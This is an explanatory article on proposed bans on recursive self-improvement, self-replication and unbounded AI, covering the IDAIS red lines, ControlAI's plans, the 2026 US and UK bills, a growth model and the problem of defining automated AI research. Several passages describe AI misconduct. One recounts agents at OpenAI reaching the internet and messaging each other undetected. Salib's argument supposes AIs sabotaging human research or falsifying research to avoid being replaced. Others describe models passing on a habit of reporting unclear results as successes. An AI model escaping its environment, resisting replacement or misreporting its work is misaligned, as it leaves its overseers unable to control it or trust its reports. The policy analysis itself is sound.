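# Bans on self-improving, self-replicating and unbounded AI

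## What the proposals would ban

Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed banning certain kinds of AI while leaving the rest legal. The proposals target AI that improves AI, AI that copies itself or keeps running with nobody in charge of it, and AI whose developers cannot show the limits of what it will do. Supporters often call these bans red lines, meaning limits that nobody should cross whatever the benefit. The proposals range from open letters to a draft treaty and two bills before national legislatures. As of early December 2026, no government had enacted any of them.

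### Models, instances and agents

Most of the plans concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of a huge set of numbers called weights and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output through multiplication and addition. To produce the weights, the developer starts with random numbers and has the network predict the next word fragment in a stretch of text. An optimisation procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward the model for giving answers that people prefer, or for solving problems whose solutions a program can check.

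So developers choose the data, the network's layout and the rewards, but they do not choose the weights, and they cannot read off from the weights what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. (The campaign group ControlAI calls an AI of this sort a "found system", because optimisation found it and no programmer wrote it.)

A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run or modify the model. Each running copy, made by loading the weights onto chips, is called an instance. A developer with enough chips can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once.

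On its own, an instance of a model takes in text or images and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. For example, if the task is to speed up a slow program, the scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result as new input. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffold stops the loop.

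Agents can also work in large groups, which is where some of the political alarm comes from. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited an episode at OpenAI that came to light in July 2026. More than 1,000 agents worked out how to reach the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. (This is the account of a politician promoting a bill.)

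### The systems at issue

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of building and improving AI systems. It ranges from an engineer asking a model to find a bug in training code to a team of agents that proposes experiments, runs them and picks the most successful ones, while people approve the budget. At the far end of the range is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved system makes the next improvement. The fear is that each improvement speeds up the next, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats such accelerating growth as plausible.

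The bans on self-replication concern an AI system that makes a working copy of itself in a place its operators did not authorise. This excludes routine copying, such as a cloud operator putting a model's weights on new machines when demand rises. The copy can include the weights or just the means to call them. For example, an agent with stolen login details for a hosted model could set itself up on a new server without copying the weights.

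Proposals often mention breakout and unsupervised persistence alongside replication. Breakout means that a system reaches computers or networks outside its assigned environment, whether or not it copies itself. Unsupervised persistence means that a system keeps running when no responsible person is overseeing it or able to stop it. An agent that its owner has forgotten, but that still works on a rented server and pays the bill, would qualify as unsupervised persistence even if it had never escaped.

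An unbounded system is one for which nobody can justify a claim about what it will not do. A pocket calculator is bounded because its code determines what it can output. A frontier model is unbounded, or at least nobody can establish its bounds by reading it. As a remedy, campaigners propose a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike with the other bans, a developer could breach this one without any model misbehaving, because lacking such an argument would be enough.

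### Scientists' red lines and campaigners' plans

The earliest proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed a statement at the Beijing meeting of 10–11 March 2024. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

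IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines, on replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The first would forbid an AI system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it would also apply to an AI that designs its own successor. The statement places the burden of proof on developers, who should show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross any of the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have frontier developers show this to their national authorities. The World Economic Forum (2025) took up the approach as "behavioural red lines", with unauthorised self-replication and breaking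 into computer systems among its examples.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), published the fullest plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. ControlAI's director presented the plan in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, which has separate segments on self-improving and unbounded AI. The plan has three phases. The bans are in Phase 0, a set of national laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing these measures, and Phase 2 would develop a science of AI that people can control.

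ControlAI then boiled the bans down for legislators. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief, would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators with the power to enforce four prohibitions:

- **No superintelligent AIs.** AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **No unbounded AIs.** Nobody should develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which the brief glosses as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern".
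- **No environmental breakout.** AI must not be able to escape its designated environment, or to access outside systems "even with authorisation" where the regulator judges the degree or scope unsafe.
- **No AIs improving AIs.** AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", and ControlAI is especially concerned with systems that people did not directly write.

Replication has no separate entry here, although the same brief names "unauthorised replication" among the capabilities the regulator should prohibit. Presumably ControlAI counts it as a form of breakout. ControlAI makes a worse mistake in the American edition of the brief, where it writes that nobody should develop a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which reverses the intended rule.

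ControlAI would add a licensing system to the prohibitions. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a data centre would need one if it can perform more than 10^17 such operations a second. A data centre at that limit would have to run continuously for about three years to reach the training threshold, so the data centre licence would cover sites much smaller than those used to train frontier models. The four prohibitions would apply even below both thresholds. The regulator in the original brief could respond to a breach by withdrawing a developer's licences, deleting its AI systems and pursuing criminal charges.

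ControlAI's rule on AI improving AI is much stricter than the Beijing one, because it applies even with human approval. If a company's staff approved and took part in every training run its agents designed, the company could reasonably claim to comply with the Beijing rule, but it would clearly breach ControlAI's.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and left the choice of lines to them. Its supporters include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. One example its organisers gave was a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

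In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the full text of a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training, track AI chips, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The ban would cover research by AI systems as well as by people, so the draft has less need to distinguish between the two.

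The Pro-Human AI Declaration would ban AI built so that it can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank, lists the declaration among its recent projects.

### The bills of September 2026

Three pieces of legislation appeared within a month. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which is based on a system's capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Sobel told Parliament that such an AI would be able to improve and replicate itself. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a text that would also monitor and restrict the "precursors"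 of superintelligence, which is how a bill of this kind could apply to systems that exist now. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and few of those become law.

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It is now before the Senate as S. 5493. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Press reports at the time mentioned only AI that surpasses humans, a much higher bar than matching them.

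The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence, or any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The first of the six characteristics is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify the system's own functions. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

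The article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, attacks the bill, but its main point is hard to dismiss. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it, and its sponsors claimed in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, frontier developers' current models already have a forbidden trait.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, proposed a narrower ban. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively self-improve or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. It would also have a federal agency license training and deployment, place independent auditors inside every frontier developer, and impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC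 reports*). Khanna drew on talks with MIRI and other safety organisations. As of 29 September, he had shared a summary of the proposal with one broadcaster but had not yet introduced the bill in the House.

Neither American plan has good prospects in its present form. In the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) gave the Sanders–Casar bill "long odds", and any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar already seems to be moving on from it. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", a day after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Within a week he was proposing a "skinny bill" on RSI alone for the new Congress, which he hoped would win some Republican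 votes.

### Permanent bans, conditional bans and calls to limit

| Proposal | Rule on AI improving AI | How long it lasts | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing statement, March 2024 | None without human approval and assistance | No end stated | Scientists' statement |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | None by or on "found systems" | Phase 0 aims at 20 years | Campaigners' plan |
| ControlAI's regulator briefs, undated | None | No end stated | Briefs for legislators |
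| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Suggested line: none without human authorisation | For governments to settle | Open letter |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Falls under limits on training and research | Until development can proceed safely | Draft without state parties |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | No autonomous self-improvement | No end stated | Declaration |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, September 2026 | Restrictions on precursors | No end stated | Private member's bill |
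| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | No system able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Ban permanent, wider pause temporary | Introduced, S. 5493 |
| Human Control Over AI Act, September 2026 | No recursive self-improvement | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Announced in summary |

The conditional bans differ in how they could end. Khanna would let a federal agency approve the activity once safeguards exist. MIRI's researchers ask for something closer to a scientific finding that the world can proceed to superintelligence without the risk of catastrophe. They expect this could take decades, so in practice their ban may be hard to distinguish from a permanent one.

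Sanders and Casar combine both kinds, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI development only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. However, the precursor clause seems to belong to the permanent ban. If current frontier models can already automate AI research, the clause would outlaw them immediately, leaving little for the pause to cover. The sponsors probably do not intend this. Casar has stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and has spoken warmly of medical breakthroughs. In their summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a model could become legal again once those capabilities were removed.

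Some of the people most worried about RSI have asked for less than a ban. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), a statement made for FLI on 28 September, urged countries to press companies to "limit" RSI until researchers have made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for the same thing. AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety alongside diplomatic gatherings, issued its own statement on RSI on 24 September. A limit could mean a cap on how much research AI systems do, a slower schedule, or human sign-off at certain steps, and Brakel does not specify which.

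The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would direct federal standards officials to track AI's progress in improving AI, but would impose no restrictions. Rep. Whitesides's office presented the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

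## Why a loop of AI improving AI is thought dangerous

The argument behind the bans on AI improving AI goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

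The modern argument starts earlier, before AI surpasses all humans. In it, a frontier developer hands more and more of its research to AI agents, until each new model noticeably shortens the time needed to develop the next. The training runs could look much as they do now, with AI systems doing the work that staff used to do, and no system would have to rewrite its own code.

One worry is that AI would improve too fast for people to test and oversee it. A developer that trains a new model once a year has months to test it and fix what it can. If big improvements arrive every month, the developer has to either hold finished models back, which its rivals may not do, or test them less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes human code review as a new bottleneck at the company, because there is now so much more code to read. Legislatures are even slower. A joint statement from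 people at several AI companies, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

The other worry is that flaws pass from one generation to the next. AI systems that do research can also write training examples, grade the next model's answers and help design its tests. If a model with a slight tendency to report unclear results as successes grades its successor's reports, it may reward the same tendency, and the tests it writes may fail to catch it. Anthropic itself says that today's rare misbehaviour could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control.

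Speed makes this worse. If a flaw appeared in one task in a thousand and became 50% more common with each generation, it would appear in about 6% of tasks after ten generations. People would have ten years to notice it if each generation took a year, but only ten months if each took a month. But the flaw would not necessarily grow. Anthropic also thinks that models might discover fixes that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none.

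### A model of the growth

Better AI can do more research, but the easy improvements run out. Economists who study innovation use a formula that puts these two effects together. Let A be the level of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each improvement becomes as the software gets better.

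While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does it, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

So every improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. The usual measure is the ratio r = λ/β, and growth accelerates when r exceeds 1.

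For example, suppose that λ = 1 and the software first doubles in 12 months. If r is 1.4, then β is about 0.71, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.29, or about 1.22, so the second doubling takes about 9.8 months (12/1.22). If r is 0.7, then β is about 1.43, and each doubling cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, so the second doubling takes 16 months.

| Value of r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
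|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12 months | 9.8 months | 8.1 months | 4.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 53 years |

With r at 1.4, the seventh doubling takes less than four months. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about five and a half years. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a chip, and r would presumably fall as developers approached it. The model is useful for judging whether growth speeds up at first, but not where it stops.

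### Estimates of r, and the need for experiments

When effort and software both grow at steady rates, r equals the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of effort, so researchers can estimate r from a field's history. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use such estimates to argue that doubling research effort generally more than doubles software performance, which would put r above 1.

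The estimates cover four fields: computer vision, linear programming (a method of optimisation), programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, and the amount of trial and error a system needs to learn a task. All four are much narrower than the general abilities an AI researcher needs. Two of them involve machine learning, and their records span only ten and four years. This seems too little evidence to be confident that r exceeds 1 for frontier models. The value of r matters because a thousandfold improvement takes eleven times as long when r is 0.7 as when it is 1.4.

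Even an r of 1.4 might not be enough for growth to accelerate, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. In the model, twice as many automated researchers means twice the research effort, but this fails if they are all waiting for the same chips. If effort instead depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, doubling the labour alone raises effort by only about 41%. With a fixed stock of chips, growth then accelerates only if r exceeds 2. At 1.4, growth slows, with the first three doublings taking 12, 14 and 16 months.

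However, developers keep buying chips, and a good researcher gets more out of each experiment. More chips could also produce superintelligence without any loop. According to *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, a team at Google DeepMind argued that this could happen even if no single model ever exceeded human level. A thousand human-level instances that multiply tenfold each year would number 100 million after five years. If they shared what they learned and thought a hundred times faster than people, together they would amount to superintelligence. The team also described six obstacles. A ban on AI improving AI would leave this route open, and closing it would require limits on chips.

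### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

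A fourfold gain in what each person produces would not make models improve four times as fast. If AI does 80% of a project's work four times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole project goes only 2.5 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites it to explain the queue for code review.

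The remaining work is largely judgement, such as choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic's tests show much faster progress on tasks where somebody else has already made those choices. In one test, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

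A more open-ended test examined how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

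Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Five months earlier, the best model had scored 51%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the test shows that models have improved, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

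None of these tests measures whether a developer's models are improving faster. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much looser than AI that builds them alone. The looser definition removes some of the conflict with the October finding, but probably not all. AI may have been making up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so it could be a major factor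 in progress while the overall pace stayed the same.

The best evidence so far of a real speed-up is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But a single increase doesn't show that r exceeds 1. Showing that would require the pace to keep rising as the models improved, without a matching rise in staff and chips.

### Would a capable AI hold back?

Good assumed that a system able to build a better one would do so. The law professor Peter Salib doubts this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts the usual reasons for worrying about powerful AI: people can't reliably give a system the goals they intend, and a powerful system with the wrong goals is dangerous. But if they are right, he argues, a system that builds a stronger successor faces the same danger, because the successor may not share its goals.

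Salib's example is an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips. It learned to pursue bending metal, because that was how it earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor finds that casting paper clips is more efficient than bending them, and it learns to pursue casting. The factory owner gets more paper clips, but building the successor was a disaster for the first system's goal. The successor uses up metal that the first system could have bent, and it has reason to get rid of the first system before that system interferes.

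The first system can't easily avoid this by passing on its real goal, because that goal is spread across weights that it can't interpret any better than people can. Even an exact copy is a competitor if the first system's goal is to bend as much metal as possible *itself*.

Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on which abilities it acquires first. Salib argues that recognising the danger is easier than improving AI, and that improving AI is easier than making a successor safe. Most people can follow the argument about the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. So Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also suggests that a few such systems could agree not to improve, and might even sabotage human research to prevent a stronger rival.

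So far AI systems have mostly done the research that developers give them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, carrying out the later rounds of its training. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which concerns systems that pursue their own goals and understand their situation, but it shows how few dangers the argument rules out. In a footnote, Salib calls it "a serious danger" that people might use AI without such awareness as a tool to improve AI, and also warns that people could push AI to superhuman levels directly.

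The bans are meant to stop a loop that a company decides to run, with a goal the company sets and chips it pays for. Salib gives a reason to worry less about an AI that starts improving itself unprompted, but not about a developer that tells it to. If he is right about the incentives, developers face a further problem, because an AI with a reason to prevent its own replacement would also have a reason to falsify the research they asked it to do.

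### If returns diminish

Other sceptics think the loop will be less dramatic than predicted. Scientific American quotes the researcher Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, and sees no cause for concern in Anthropic's figures. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic has an interest in sounding powerful, and Fortune (2026) noted that it was preparing to go public when it published its figures. But it included many caveats that an advertisement would have left out.

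Anthropic itself describes a version of the sceptics' scenario, in which progress levels off because larger training runs can't produce good research judgement or because developers run short of chips and electricity. It considers this unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet. That reply is weaker than it seems, because developers have kept adding chips and researchers, so capabilities could have kept rising even with an r well below 1.

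But the loop could still be dangerous with diminishing returns. Suppose that r is only 0.7 and that automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With λ = 1, the time for the software to double drops from 12 months to 1.2. Each later doubling takes about a third longer than the one before, as the sceptics expect. Yet the software doubles seven times in the first two years and becomes 128 times better, compared with four times better at the old pace. This calculation probably overstates the gain, because ten times the effort would probably not give ten times the pace, especially with limited chips. Still, even a fraction of that gain could come too quickly for a developer's testing, or for any law then under debate, to keep up. Flaws could also pass from each model to its successor, whatever the value of r.

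## Where assisted research ends and banned self-improvement begins

A law against AI improving AI has to define which research it covers. This is hard because frontier developers already use AI in almost every part of building AI, and some of those uses are years old.

### AI that already improves AI

In the most familiar example, an engineer describes a change to the training software and a code assistant writes it. Models also write synthetic training data, such as maths problems with worked solutions, when developers want more examples of a skill than people have written. Other models grade answers during training, and the grades serve as rewards. In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) calls synthetic data and AI graders standard building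 blocks of frontier models.

In architecture search, a program generates candidate layouts for a network, tests them and keeps the ones that score best. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using this method on probes, small classifiers that read a larger model's internal signals. Researchers gave a simple probe to AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, which generated and tested about 2,500 designs in a single job.

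AlphaEvolve can also tune the low-level code that runs on AI chips. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best correct versions go into a database from which the next round starts.

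According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent of that name found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini, which made that code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, the agent had sped up the training of its own underlying models. AlphaEvolve tunes such code in days, while experts used to take weeks. It also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing worldwide. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips.

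A 1% saving is far from an intelligence explosion, but it is literally a case of AI improving AI. Weston and Foerster's table of meanings for "self-improvement" includes both ordinary training and a system that designs its own successors, so a law that used the term without defining it could refer to either.

### Found systems and machine speed

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* tries to limit the ban by applying it only to found systems, which are AIs produced by optimisation rather than written by people. A found system may not improve another found system. People may still improve AI, and hand-written code may still optimise other hand-written code. Ordinary training also seems to be allowed, since people wrote the procedure that adjusts the weights.

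The definition came up in the online discussion of the plan. One critic wanted more emphasis on ControlAI's other three conditions. The critic thought the ban on AIs improving AIs addressed few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. ControlAI's side replied that the ban applied only to found systems, so it would affect a very small part of AI activity and leave most harmless software alone. Another reader then asked whether "found system" covered nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT, because optimisation had produced their weights. If so, the reader wrote, the ban was "still fairly onerous".

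The reader is right about the definition, but the ban is narrower because it applies only when there is a found system on both sides. It wouldn't affect someone who uses ChatGPT to write a novel or a payroll program. Inside a frontier developer, though, there is nearly always a found system on both sides, so this requirement exempts ordinary software but does little to resolve the critic's dilemma. A strict ban would stop Anthropic's engineers from using Claude on training code, at a company where Claude writes most of the code. A looser ban would need a limit on how much AI help is allowed.

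On the Future of Life Institute podcast, ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, leaned towards the looser version. Miotti's example of a clear breach was GPT-4 "considerably" helping with the development of GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development would be legal, as would using it to design chips, which Nvidia does. The host also asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses that code to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti called the whole matter a spectrum and left edge cases to the courts. But frontier developers now do much of their work the way the host described, so it is no longer an edge case.

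Even some older practices would breach a strict ban. When OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT, the rewards came from a second neural network that had learned to predict which answers people preferred. So one found system was already improving another in 2022.

AlphaEvolve is hard to classify for a different reason. It produces readable code that an engineer could in principle have written, but an automated search found that code by maximising a score, so the code itself might count as a found system. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Miotti's exemption for chip design would presumably allow this, but the ban could forbid AlphaEvolve's work on the code that runs on the chips. Both kinds of work make it cheaper to train the next Gemini.

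Miotti worries mainly that found systems could improve one another "at machine speed", too fast for people to keep up. A legal limit on speed is attractive because it would leave slow, assisted research alone, but Miotti gave no figure, and it isn't obvious which speed to measure. AlphaEvolve does in days what took engineers weeks, so a limit on the speed of individual tasks would cover it. A limit on how often new models appear would not, and it might also miss a developer that had automated everything except the decision of when to release a model.

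### Review and approval

Another approach is to measure how much of the research is done without anyone checking it. This directly addresses the fear that flaws will pass from one model to the next, because people are unlikely to catch a flaw in work that nobody reads.

However, the law would have to define what counts as checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So a developer could truthfully say that all its code gets reviewed, even if no person had looked at it. A test that required human review would still have to specify whether reading only the AI reviewer's summary is enough.

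*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) measures a developer's dependence on AI. It defines agents as having automated most of a developer's research and engineering once giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers.

Anthropic may already have crossed that threshold. If all its research staff had the fourfold gain that the median respondent reported in the March poll, giving up AI would cut their output by three quarters, while laying off half of them would cut it by about half. Any gain above twofold would cross the threshold, so Anthropic could have overestimated the gain considerably and still be past it. But Clymer and colleagues meant the threshold as a deadline for having safeguards ready, and say that crossing it should not trigger anything by itself.

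The Beijing statement relies on human approval and assistance, but as Clymer and colleagues point out, nobody has settled what makes approval meaningful. The effect of requiring approval at every step depends on how large a step is.

In the probe project, nobody could sensibly have approved 2,500 designs one by one. The researchers typically ran a small job, checked the results on measures the search had not been optimising, and worked out why the results were worse there before starting a larger job. They approved every job and understood what they were approving, but they approved almost none of the individual designs. If a rule requiring approval of each step counts a whole job as one step, a developer whose jobs last a month could comply by making twelve decisions a year.

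### Closed loops

Control engineers distinguish between open and closed loops. A heater on a timer is an open loop because the room's temperature doesn't affect it, while a heater with a thermostat is a closed loop. The online essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* applies this distinction to AI. An open-loop AI needs someone else to improve it, which gives a person the chance to object. The essay therefore proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. Its author guesses that this would make people perhaps 20% safer.

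This test comes closer than the others to the idea of a runaway process, but the author admits it is easy to get round. Two open loops could form a closed one if one company's model wrote training data for a second company's model, which then wrote training data for the first. Neither model would be improving itself, but together they would do what the moratorium is meant to prevent. A system may also look open at one level and be closed at another, as when a chatbot with fixed weights changes its behaviour through its memory.

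Unless the test is limited to AI research, it would also cover far too much. One commenter pointed out that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and some heating systems work in a similar way. Another suggested that a loop is closed only if an *evaluation* of the output, not just the output itself, returns to the system. AlphaEvolve meets this stricter definition because scores determine which programs it builds on next. But its loop covers only one piece of code, and people choose that code and write the scoring rules.

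### The size of the gain

It is also possible to ignore who does the work and look only at the result. Clymer and colleagues propose a second threshold of this kind. Agents would cross it if they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), with little computing and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. (The paper defines "little" computing as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. That is a strange sense of "little", and possibly a slip for a hundredth.)

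A ban triggered by this would come very late. The trigger also depends on what agents *could* do, and the surest way to find out is to let them try.

A lower threshold would need a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up AI progress. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of a regulatory plan from OpenAI, argues that a duty to monitor RSI can't bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it. In August 2026 the think tank IFP noted that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while those of the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. METR's November estimate is closer to Anthropic's view, but a developer facing prosecution would cite whichever benchmark showed the least speed-up.

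IFP also mentions that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. A developer in that position would pass a test based on gains even with no people involved in the research. That is the right result if the danger is speed, but not if the danger is that flaws build up unnoticed.

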